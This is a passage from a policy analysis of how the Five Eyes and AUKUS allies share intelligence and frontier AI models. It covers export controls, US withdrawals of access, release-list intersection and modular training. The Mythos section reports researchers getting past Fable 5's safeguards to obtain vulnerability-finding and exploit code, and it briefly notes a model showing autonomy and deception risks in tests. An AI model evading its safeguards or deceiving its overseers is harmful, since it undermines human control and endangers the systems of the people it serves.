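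Even a document with the right release list may need an export licence. American law requires government approval before a company sends military equipment or technical data abroad. DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security*, a Pentagon training text, explains that a company also exports controlled data if it shows the data to a foreigner or describes it aloud, even inside the United States. Intelligence officers distinguish disclosure from release, but the export rules cover both. If similar rules applied to a joint AI lab's research, an American researcher could break the law by explaining an algorithmic insight to a Dutch colleague without a licence.

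Since 1 September 2024, a State Department exemption for AUKUS has let approved organisations in the three countries exchange defence equipment, technical data and services, both classified and unclassified, without a licence for each transfer (Federal Register, 2024). American companies qualify by registering with the department, unless something else bars them. British and Australian companies become "Authorised Users" after they sign a set of conditions and their own government reviews them.

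AUKUS works more like the UKUSA agreement than like the American release rules. The governments vet participants in advance and list what they want to withhold, and the participants can share everything else. But each AUKUS country writes its own list of exclusions, whereas UKUSA required mutual consent to exclude products.

The rule also relaxes the nationality test. A British or Australian employee with a second citizenship may receive classified items if one of the three governments has cleared him to at least the equivalent of Secret, and if he and his employer meet the other conditions.

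### What the exemption leaves out

The American Excluded Technology List covers much of what the partners would most like to develop together. It includes missile technology that an international agreement restricts, a range of classified countermeasures, and some classified electronics for gathering intelligence. It also includes anti-tamper technology, which stops someone who has captured or bought a device from taking it apart to learn how it works.

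Officials narrowed the list of exclusions before the exemption began. They removed a separate exclusion for source code and another for classified manufacturing know-how in certain electronics and sensors. But after consulting the Pentagon, they added some classified intelligence equipment, because the release of technology for using NSA data in that equipment had to be decided case by case.

Several entries restrict a finished product less than the knowledge behind it, much as the UKUSA agreement did. A company may send a device with anti-tamper protection installed if nothing else on the list covers the device, but it needs separate approval to send the protective technology itself. The entry on submarines and other underwater craft excludes the manufacturing know-how and engineering analysis for crewed vessels and for classified payloads.

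The exclusions also cover expertise. One commenter on the rule described the Australian defence department hiring an American company to advise it on a listed intelligence system, based on Australia's own classified information. The State Department replied in the Federal Register (2025) that the company can't use the exemption if the advice itself is classified, even if no American hardware or data is transferred. The United States regulates such services partly to keep control of American know-how.

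A company can still apply for a licence to export an item on the list, and for some transfers it can use a different exemption. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and estimated that the list would have kept about 18 per cent of them out of the AUKUS exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. More than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorised Users by the end of 2025.

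These figures suggest a real improvement, but they are weak evidence about Pillar II in particular. A request for a spare part counts the same as a request for the design of a new sensor, and the most ambitious projects are the most likely to involve excluded technology. The department also can't count projects that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal. Before the exemption was final, the United States Studies Centre's *Assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* reported that people involved in all three countries feared the exclusions would "stymie" Pillar II.

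American control also continues after the transfer. A British company that receives a part under the exemption needs American approval to send it to Norway. The same applies to equipment the company builds from American technical data. One commenter suggested letting the country that held the item approve such transfers to NATO and Five Eyes partners in support of AUKUS, but the State Department declined. A joint lab that adopted this principle would have to decide whether using one American training method is enough to make a model count as American.

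The exemption lifts only the licence requirement. NOFORN markings and other security rules still apply, so people on a joint project have to satisfy both export and security officials. Export law may allow an engineer to send a drawing to her Australian partner while a NOFORN marking forbids it.

### AUKUS in 2026

In October 2024, a month after the exemption began, two senior House Republicans pressed the White House to go further (Robertson, 2024, *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK*). The partnership was then in doubt for several months while the Trump administration reviewed it. The Pentagon endorsed it in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Pentagon Endorses Aukus Security Pact After Five-Month Review*).

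By then, many companies were clearly not making full use of the new freedom. On 18 February 2026, senior American and Australian officials exchanged letters encouraging companies to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications". The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026), a factsheet it wrote with the Pentagon, explains that the letters only clarified how the two departments expected companies to apply the existing rules and did not change the law.

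The companies' caution looks much like the habit of marking papers NOFORN. A company that relies on an exemption must judge for itself whether the item is on the excluded list, and it may face penalties if it is wrong. A licence takes longer, but the government makes the decision. British companies had similar difficulties. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a parliamentary report from April, notes that British companies, especially smaller ones, needed to make more use of the export reforms.

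American officials still thought the list was too long. In March, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told a Senate committee that the list was an "800-pound gorilla" and had to shrink, and that the administration might ask Congress to change the law. Salem (2026), in *State Dept*, reported his testimony and described the list as technologies that the United States may not share even with close allies. That overstates the restriction, since companies can still apply for licences. DiNanno's complaint shows that faster licensing had not satisfied the department in charge of it.

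Pillar II has produced modest results so far. In April the UK Parliament Defence Committee concluded that it would struggle to restore its credibility after a disappointing start. The U.S. Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting* records that the three defence ministers reaffirmed their commitment in Singapore on 30 May. The governments announced the first "signature project" the same day. The British government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) describes it as payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery starting in 2027. If any of those payloads are classified, the know-how behind them may well fall under the exclusion for underwater craft, and the partners would then need licences or another exemption to share it.

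Sharing rules only partly explain the slow progress. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (December 2026), an Australian policy brief by Bryce Barros for ASPI, credits the partners with useful arrangements for cooperation and experiments. Barros worries that successful trials don't lead to decisions to buy and field equipment. He wants the partners to start from a shared military problem and measure how long they take to get a solution into use. By that measure, a project could give an engineer in Adelaide every American document she asked for within a day and still fail because no navy had agreed to buy the result.

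## What happens when the strongest member withdraws access?

The United States has several times stopped or reduced intelligence sharing with a partner during a political dispute, and in 2026 it did something similar with AI models. In each case, what the partner kept depended on whether it held copies or had only been using an American service.

### New Zealand and the nuclear ships

In July 1984 New Zealanders elected a Labour government under David Lange, which had promised to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. The US Navy refused to confirm or deny whether any ship carried nuclear weapons, so the new government could not find out which ships to bar by asking. Early in 1985 it turned away the USS *Buchanan*, a destroyer that ran on conventional fuel but could carry nuclear weapons.

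The United States cancelled joint exercises and cut much of the intelligence it supplied. In August 1986 it also suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 defence treaty between the two countries and Australia. American officials worried that other allies would copy the ban if New Zealand faced no consequences. New Zealand's parliament wrote the ban into law the following year.

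New Zealand lost most of the military intelligence and finished assessments it had received directly from the Americans, but signals intelligence was harder to cut off because its own agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau, did part of the network's collection. The journalist Nicky Hager, from whose book *Secret Power* (1996) Lange learned about the network, concluded that this exchange continued largely intact. In 1989 the bureau opened a station at Waihopai, in the South Island, to intercept satellite communications. The NSA would have lost some of its coverage of the South Pacific by expelling New Zealand, which probably helps explain why signals cooperation continued despite the political dispute.

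Australia, Britain and Canada could keep sharing their own intelligence with New Zealand. But the third-party rule prevented them from passing on American reports, so an Australian analyst writing a paper for New Zealand had to leave out anything that came from the United States. The group code ACGU, which covers every Five Eyes country except New Zealand, is probably left over from this period.

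New Zealand regained access slowly. It sent special forces to Afghanistan after the September 2001 attacks, and relations improved over the following decade. According to an American embassy cable that WikiLeaks released in 2010, the two governments fully restored their intelligence cooperation in August 2009 and agreed not to announce it. New Zealand has never repealed the ban. An American warship next visited in November 2016, after the prime minister said he was satisfied that it complied with New Zealand law.

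The pressure did not change New Zealand's policy in 24 years. It may have discouraged other allies from adopting similar bans, but that is hard to show.

### Ukraine in March 2025

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine, which is not a Five Eyes member, relied on American intelligence to find targets and get early warning of missiles. On 5 March 2025, five days after President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had paused this support. On 11 March, after talks with Ukrainian officials in Jeddah, the United States agreed to lift the pause immediately.

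The pause also affected allies that held American material. The *Financial Times* reported that Washington had formally barred them from passing American intelligence to Ukraine, and the *Daily Mail* reported that British agencies and military units had been ordered not to pass on American material marked "Rel UKR", meaning releasable to Ukraine. If the reports are right, Washington withdrew a permission already marked on documents that Britain held.

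Both accounts relied on unnamed officials, and the ban was difficult to police. Some officials told the *Financial Times* that allies with their own people in Ukraine would probably keep passing on useful material. They did not expect this to include the time-sensitive intelligence that Ukraine needed to strike mobile targets.

Washington also suspended Ukraine's accounts on a US government service that supplies commercial satellite images. Maxar, which produces many of the images, confirmed the suspension. Ukrainian officers could keep the images they had downloaded, but a picture of a Russian missile launcher is little use once the launcher has moved. Losing a service can badly hurt a government that needs fresh information every day, even if it keeps its whole archive.

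### The order on the peace talks

On 21 August 2025, CBS News reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had ordered US agencies not to share intelligence about the Russia-Ukraine peace negotiations with foreign partners, including the other Five Eyes countries. Her memo, dated 20 July, made the material NOFORN and limited its circulation within the US government to the agencies that had produced each item. According to CBS, the order did not appear to cover diplomatic information from outside the intelligence agencies or military information that Ukraine needed for its defence.

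This order cut off only one subject of the exchange. Every government withholds some papers on its negotiating position, and Britain had its own aims in the talks. The order may still have broken the UKUSA rule against excluding a subject from the signals intelligence exchange without the partner's agreement, but outsiders can't tell because the current terms are secret.

Weaker partners can withhold intelligence too. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it believed that American strikes on them were illegal. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, denied the story. Britain could have done this because it collects intelligence in the Caribbean that the Americans use. Allies have much less to withhold when it comes to the most advanced AI models.

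### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. The company gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems. Before the government intervened, organisations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos, including some that ran power, water and health services, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that Anthropic had opened the programme to Europe on 2 June, and that the recipients included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

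On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit their most capable models for government testing before release. Participation was voluntary, and the testing period was 30 days, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Ten days later the government used a compulsory power. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or transferring it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which also covered "deemed exports", the legal term for transfers to foreigners inside the United States.

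The order therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. A Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office would have needed a licence to use a model she had helped to train. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), the company suspended both models for everyone, including American hospitals and banks that the order didn't target.

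#### Why the government acted

Lutnick warned in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed it could get around the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks.

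The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use a flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details and that other public models could find the same flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models found the flaws in Amazon's report, and every model tested could write the same attack code.

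Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it made a specific claim, based on its tests, that others can check. If the claim is right, Amazon's technique unlocked nothing that attackers could not get elsewhere. A government might still reasonably fear that someone would soon find a more dangerous technique, since Anthropic itself expected that people would eventually find broader ways around its safeguards.

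The order went through less procedure than a refusal to release an intelligence report, which requires written reasons and can be appealed. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

### "Trusted partners" and the return of access

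The G7 leaders met at Evian in France the following week. Representatives of several countries discussed wider access to American models, mainly with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner on 15 June. Under the plan, Washington would give access to selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Louise Marie Hurel judged in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that nothing conclusive came out of the meeting.

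Later in June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries jointly warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes them as writing, "The timeline is not years, it is months." At the time, four of the five countries could not use the model that had caused the most alarm, because the fifth had barred their citizens from it.

The restrictions then spread to a second company when the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

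On 26 June Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees, or its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

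The annex works like a release list, though no official called it one. It names organisations, whereas the intelligence marking REL TO names countries. It is also less strict about nationality. A French engineer could use the model if she worked for an approved American company, but not if she worked for a French power company that the annex didn't list. The first organisations to regain access were American.

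The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing future models, and report malicious activity. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

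Lifting the legal ban did not immediately restore foreign organisations' previous access. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the administration as still blocking allies from the most powerful models. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two developers had previously chosen those companies themselves.

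### Britain's testers wait their turn

The next restriction affected Britain's AI Security Institute, whose job was to find dangers in the models. Britain set up the institute in 2023, and the leading American companies had voluntarily let it test models before release. Anthropic had included it in the weeks of testing before Fable 5 came out.

On 24 September *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told *Politico* that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.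 The official said the US was going first "because they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to a group of American organisations while it discussed wider access with the government. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to the institute. The institute's director publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have access.

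The administration seems to have reversed the request within weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that it had done so and that American developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters asked the White House and both companies for comment and got no immediate answer, according to its account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal allows but does not require companies to share models with Britain.

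Two days later Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 agreement on AI security. They promised regular exchanges on what the newest models can do, emerging risks and testing methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) also provides for sharing information "through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".

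That clause is a rare official link between the Five Eyes and findings about AI, though the announcement does not mention markings or release lists. It could help if, for example, British testers discovered that a model hides its mistakes and wanted to warn the Canadian government securely, but it cannot provide the model itself. If the finding came from the US government, the third-party rule would also require American consent before Britain passed it on.

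### What the allies were left with

| Case | What the United States stopped | What the ally kept | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, from 1985 | Most military intelligence and assessments that it had supplied directly | Most of the signals intelligence exchange, old reports, and the other partners' own intelligence | About 24 years |
| Ukraine, March 2025 | Intelligence, including American material held by allies, and accounts for satellite pictures | Reports and pictures already received, and help from other countries | Less than a week |
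| Other Five Eyes members, July 2025 | Intelligence on the Russia-Ukraine peace talks | The exchange on other subjects | No end date in the CBS report |
| Users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All use of both models | Work the models had already done, such as lists of software flaws | Under three weeks for Fable 5; longer for some foreign users of Mythos 5 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, September 2026 | New models before American testing | Its own methods and earlier results | Just over two weeks between the press reports of the request and its reversal |

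A company that hosts a model can end access in minutes, because users never have a copy. Suppose a Danish water company had used Mythos 5 to examine half of its control software by 12 June. It would keep the list of flaws from that half, but without another tool it could not examine the rest or check whether its repairs had worked.

Withdrawing intelligence is slower and leaves more behind. A government can stop sending reports, but the partner keeps the old ones, and its analysts remember what they read. The government can then only forbid the partner to use or share what it has, as Washington reportedly did with the "Rel UKR" material, and hope the partner obeys.

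Model weights would be even harder to withdraw than intelligence reports. A report on troop positions may be out of date within hours, whereas a copied model keeps working for as long as its holder has suitable computers. The supplier could withhold newer versions and repairs, leaving the copy to gradually fall behind, but could not remove the abilities the copy already had. Axios similarly describes powerful models that anyone can download as "impossible to recall".

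This gives the strongest member a reason to offer only hosted access, which it can share more freely than weights because it can switch it off later. The ally would rather hold the weights, and the events of June strengthened that preference. For a joint AI lab, a promise of access to a hosted model is therefore worth less than a copy of the weights, even if the model is identical.

Reciprocity also protects allies less in the AI cases. When the United States reduced New Zealand's access, it had a reason to preserve the signals intelligence work because it received intercepts in return. Most foreign users of Fable 5 paid Anthropic but provided nothing that the US government would miss within a month.

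Britain's testers are an exception, because they find things that Americans need to know. In July the AI Security Institute saw alarming behaviour from Mythos 5 during cyber tests. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, the institute said this was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. An administration that delays such tests may protect its own systems for a few weeks but learn later about a fault in the model. The *Telegraph*'s report doesn't establish whether this consideration led to the reversal.

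### Should the United States go first?

The American case for going first is partly that a model that finds flaws in widely used software can help whoever gets it first. The government therefore wants time to repair its own networks before the model reaches more people. Each foreign recipient also adds employees and computers that a Chinese or Russian intelligence service could target. Unlike Britain, the United States has legal authority over the companies and can order a halt if testing finds something dangerous.

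This argument is reasonable for a short delay but weakens as the delay grows, because allies run much of the same software and attackers may obtain a similar model elsewhere. It also applies better to hundreds of companies than to one government institute that had already tested models from the same developers. A rule that Britain and the United States start testing on the same day would have added little security risk for the Americans, unless they believed that the institute itself might leak.

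The allies' main complaint is dependence. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe Europe's best cyber tool as one that a private company grants access to, under a licence that a foreign government can revoke at will. A hospital network that builds its defences around such a tool has to plan for losing it at any time. The June outage was short, but when it began nobody knew it would be.

Hurel accepts that national security is a legitimate concern and that vetted experts may need more access than the public, but she objects to how Washington decides. Under the June executive order, a classified threshold determines which models the government sees before everyone else, so an ally can't know whether a delay follows a rule or current politics. She contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published powers to demand information and evaluate models. She also asks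 whether a cyber review needs 30 days or that was just the period the negotiators could agree on.

She proposes published criteria for triggering a review and for qualifying as a trusted partner, and limits on the time and scope of government access. Published criteria would have given allies a standard to appeal to after the order of 12 June, and a company could have prepared for the order, for instance by verifying its customers' nationality in advance. They would not have prevented the order, since a government can suspend its own rules in an emergency.

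Some allies have responded by looking for other suppliers. According to RUSI, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British model. Hurel expects other countries to rely more on open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a Chinese model of this kind. American restrictions will work against one of their stated aims if they push allies towards Chinese models.

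In Japan, Sakana AI launched a system called Fugu Ultra in June and advertised it as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". It switches between publicly available models, so it can keep working if one of them disappears. But some of those models come from American companies, and an order covering all the American models would leave it with far fewer to switch to.

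## What happens when findings with different release lists are combined?

A report that draws on several findings may go only to members on every finding's release list, so the report's own list is the intersection of those lists. Without this rule, the report could reveal a finding to members its originator had excluded.

If an American analyst writes a paragraph from two sources, one marked REL TO USA, AUS, GBR and the other REL TO USA, CAN, GBR, only the United States and Britain may read it. Australia is missing from one list and Canada from the other.

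### The rule in the American manual

Officials follow the same rule when they derive a document's top line from its paragraph markings. Under ODNI's markings manual, if the paragraphs have different REL TO lists, the top line keeps only the countries common to all of them. Officials may expand a group code into its member countries before comparing lists, so a document with one paragraph open to all the Five Eyes and another open only to New Zealand can be released only to New Zealand. If no partner is on every list, the document becomes NOFORN.

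ODNI's guidance calls the result the "most protective marking", but when lists overlap, neither source may have a marking that is the most protective. In the example, neither list is stricter than the other, and the top line, REL TO USA, GBR, is a list that neither source carried.

The manual is stricter than a plain intersection of the release lists when a release decision is still pending. If one paragraph is marked RELIDO, which leaves its release to a disclosure official, the document's top line is NOFORN. That can keep the whole report from Australia, even if Australia may read the other forty paragraphs and the official might well have approved the remaining one.

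When paragraphs carry different permissions for the same country, the more restrictive one applies to the whole document. If Iraq may keep a copy of one paragraph but only view another, the document is DISPLAY ONLY for Iraq.

The intersection is the largest audience a combined product may have, but the right audience is sometimes smaller, because a combination can reveal more than its parts. For example, the electricity bills of three data centres may each be harmless, while a table of all three shows the size of a secret training run. The manual allows officials to restrict such a compilation more tightly than any of its items, provided they explain when the items can circulate separately.

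Paragraph markings make the rule much less restrictive. A report with 20 sources in 20 separate paragraphs can go to each partner without the paragraphs that partner isn't cleared to see, and under the manual, authors should keep unrestricted information out of restricted paragraphs where they can. But this doesn't help with a conclusion based on all 20 sources, which is often the part the reader wants.

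### How quickly lists shrink

Suppose a member is on each source's release list with probability p, independently of the other lists. The probability that the member is allowed to see a product made from n sources is then pⁿ.

| Number of sources | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

A partner allowed to read nine-tenths of the individual findings could read only about one in eight of the products that draw on 20 of them. If each of the European Future AI Initiative's eight public founders had that level of access, on average about one of them could read such a product, and in roughly a third of cases none could.

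Real release lists aren't independent. An originator who trusts Canada with one report on a subject will probably trust it with the next, and standing arrangements open whole topics at once. This positive correlation keeps more members on the combined list. Suppose a member is on 99 per cent of the lists for half of the lab's topics and 81 per cent for the other half, an average of 90 per cent. If each product draws its 20 sources from a single topic, the member can see about 42 per cent of products, compared with 12 per cent if the lists were independent. If every source in a project has the same list, the member can see 90 per cent of products, however many sources each one uses.

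This is another argument for sorting material by task, as the Melbourne centre and the Afghan network did. Giving each finding its own release list does the most damage when people combine findings, even though it looks more precise.

Release lists can also overlap less than they would by chance. If ten sources each exclude a different member of a ten-member lab, the combined product can't be released to anyone, even though each source can be released to nine members.

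Officials can ask originators to add a country to the release list or to supply a tearline. If a product draws on 50 sources and each has a 90 per cent chance of listing a given member (p = 0.9), that member is missing from five lists on average, and a single refusal keeps it from seeing the product. If originators agreed to four out of five requests, the member would still see about 36 per cent of 50-source products.

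### Who can relax a restriction?

Computer scientists have studied the same problem since the 1970s, because programs also combine data with different restrictions. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) describes a system by its security classes, the permitted flows between them, and an operator that gives the class of anything made from two sources. *Examples of Lattices*, a declassified article in the NSA's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, calls her model possibly the most important use of lattices.

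For releasability, each possible release list is a class, and the operator that combines classes is intersection. Information may flow from {USA, AUS, GBR} to {USA, GBR}, but never to a list that adds a country. If the United States is always included, the Five Eyes have 16 possible lists, since each of the other four countries is either included or not. These lists form a lattice, so any two of them have one least restrictive list that respects both. For {USA, AUS, GBR} and {USA, CAN, GBR}, it is {USA, GBR}. The list {USA} would also be safe, but it would exclude Britain unnecessarily.

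A computer can use this lattice to work out who may read a report. But the lattice doesn't record who can change who may read it, and originator control (ORCON) depends on that information. In 1989 Graubart argued that the two standard kinds of access control could not enforce ORCON. Under one, a file's owner sets its permissions, so anyone who copies the file owns the copy and can open it to others. Under the other, a central authority sets levels for everybody, so the originator has no say. In 1990 McCollum and colleagues proposed "owner-retained access control", in which the original owner's list stays attached to the data when people copy it or merge it with other data.

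In 1997 Myers and Liskov published a more flexible version, the decentralised label model. A label in this model contains one reader list for each owner. Suppose the Australian and Canadian teams in a joint lab each contribute a finding to a report. Its label would be:

{Australia: AUS, GBR, USA; Canada: CAN, GBR, USA}

A reader must satisfy every owner's policy, so only Britain and the United States qualify. According to *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026), a program may relax a policy only if it has authority to act for that policy's owner. *Secure Information Flow Connections* (2020) points out that the other owners' policies stay in force, so no owner acting alone can open the report to everyone.

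If Australia adds Canada to its list, Canada can read the report immediately because it is already on its own list. If Australia adds New Zealand, New Zealand still can't read the report until Canada adds it too. An official who had only the finished report, marked REL TO USA, GBR, would not know that Australia's approval alone could give Canada access. A JOINT marking would be even clumsier, because every co-owner has to approve a new recipient, including those with no objection to it.

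*Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012) uses labels written as logical formulas, which can also express alternatives. A lab could use such a label to require permission from Australia and from either Britain or Canada.

American agencies have already automated part of originator control. ODNI's *ORCON Need-To-Know Access* is a technical standard for automatically deciding whether a person may have an ORCON item, by comparing the item's markings with the system's information about that person. Previously, local systems used different interpretations of the policies and produced different results. Using any of these models in a joint AI lab is an extrapolation, but the software problem is largely solved for documents.

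### A trained model has no paragraphs

An official can cut the restricted paragraphs out of a report, but in ordinary training every document adjusts the same weights, so nobody can separate out what came from one member's data. If a model counts as a product of everything it learned from, its release list is the intersection of the lists on thousands or millions of documents. By the arithmetic above, that leaves almost no one who may receive it.

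Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) apply this rule to companies in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*. They work at Microsoft, whose customers fine-tune existing models by training them further on their own documents. An employee may use the fine-tuned model only if she may read every confidential document in its training data. This applies even to people who only send the model questions, because models can repeat passages from their training data or reveal the substance in other words.

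Bhatt and colleagues recognize that few people or none may qualify, so they choose the documents and the users together. They draw a graph that links each document to everyone allowed to read it, then look for a biclique, which is a group of documents and a group of users in which every user is linked to every document.

Imagine a lab with 2,000 documents. All five members may read 1,000 of them, everyone except New Zealand may read another 600, and only the United States and Britain may read the last 400. The lab has three sensible options:

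| Members who get the model | Documents it can learn from | Links (members × documents) |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| All except New Zealand | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| United States and Britain | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Choosing the group with the most links produces the four-member model. Finding the best group is computationally hard in general, so Bhatt and colleagues start with each existing access list, collect the documents it covers, and add anyone else who is allowed to read all of them. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning uses a version of this method. Counting links doesn't account for the political consequences of leaving New Zealand out, although Bhatt and colleagues suggest that some users or documents could be given more weight.

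The lab also has to choose before training. If Canada later withdraws Australia's access to a document, an official can quickly change the marking, but the model will already have learned from the document.

Removing the knowledge afterwards doesn't work reliably. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried existing methods on models with between 67 million and 8 billion parameters (individual weights). No method achieved all three of their goals, which were to remove one ability, keep neighbouring ones, and stop someone with the weights from restoring what was removed. In all five runs of one experiment, they suppressed a model's skill in the programming language Perl without much other damage, but further training on just eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance. In another experiment, models that had become much worse at completing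 facts about geography still picked the true answer every time when asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate.

These were harmless stand-ins for secrets, tested in models much smaller than the leading ones. Still, a lab that wants different versions of a model for different members would be unwise to train one model on everything and plan to delete the restricted parts later.

### Training the modules separately

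The cleanest way to keep restricted data separate is to never train the shared weights on it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model with 7 billion parameters trained on public text. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes the public part, and trains an additional module on its own data. The frozen part gives all the owners a common reference, so modules trained in different places can work together. A router then selects which modules process each piece of text.

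Somebody builds the full model by collecting the modules and joining their router entries. Nobody needs access to all the data. The operator can exclude one owner's data by leaving out that owner's module, without retraining.

Shi and colleagues tested a version with 37 billion parameters and seven modules, trained on text that stood in for private collections, such as news, code and mathematics. They report an average relative improvement of 41 per cent over the public model. In their largest comparison, the average score rose from 42.4 to 52.4, a smaller but still large gain of about 24 per cent. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks.

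Separation lowered performance somewhat. In a smaller comparison with four data sets, the modular model scored 47.8 on average. An ordinary model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but it used about twice the computing power. With equal computing power and half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3.

In a joint lab, each module could have its own release list, and each member would receive the public part plus the modules open to it. This use of FlexOlmo is an extrapolation, but it fits the design well because a member's copy would not contain the modules closed to it. The intersection rule would still apply inside each module. If Germany had some data for everyone and some only for France, it would have to train two modules or restrict both sets to France. The method separates data but not know-how, so a secret training technique used for the public part would affect every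 member's copy.

A member that receives a module may be able to recover some of the data behind it. Shi and colleagues gave their models the opening words of 10,000 mathematical documents and generated ten continuations of each. The mathematics module's own model produced near-copies of 1.6 per cent of the documents, and the combined model produced near-copies of 0.7 per cent. A public model that had not been trained on the data produced near-copies of 0.1 per cent, because some texts are predictable from their first lines.

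Whether 0.7 per cent is acceptable depends on what a release list is supposed to guarantee. Shi and colleagues leave the decision to the data owners. For sensitive material they recommend differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any single record can influence the model. Bhatt and colleagues reject such probabilistic protection for confidential company data. They argue that it protects individual records, while a company's secrets usually appear in many related documents, and that protecting all of them would make the model nearly useless. Their objection is strong for a weapons test described in fifty memos, but weaker for a collection of medical questions, where leaking one or two would do little harm.

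### Confining knowledge within one training run

A lab might prefer to train on all its data at once and steer the restricted knowledge into weights it can remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this approach. In one experiment, what a 0.7-billion-parameter model learned from 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "genome", was directed into a small set of internal units, and those units were then deleted. Even after some retraining on virology, the model's prediction error had risen by 0.182 on text related to biological weapons and by only 0.032 on general web text.

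In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method into selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of the model for the restricted subject. When the model trains on a labelled document about that subject, the software discards every change the document would have made outside the reserved part. For some of the general text, the software switches the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, but can also keep a complete version for trusted users, so one run produces two models.

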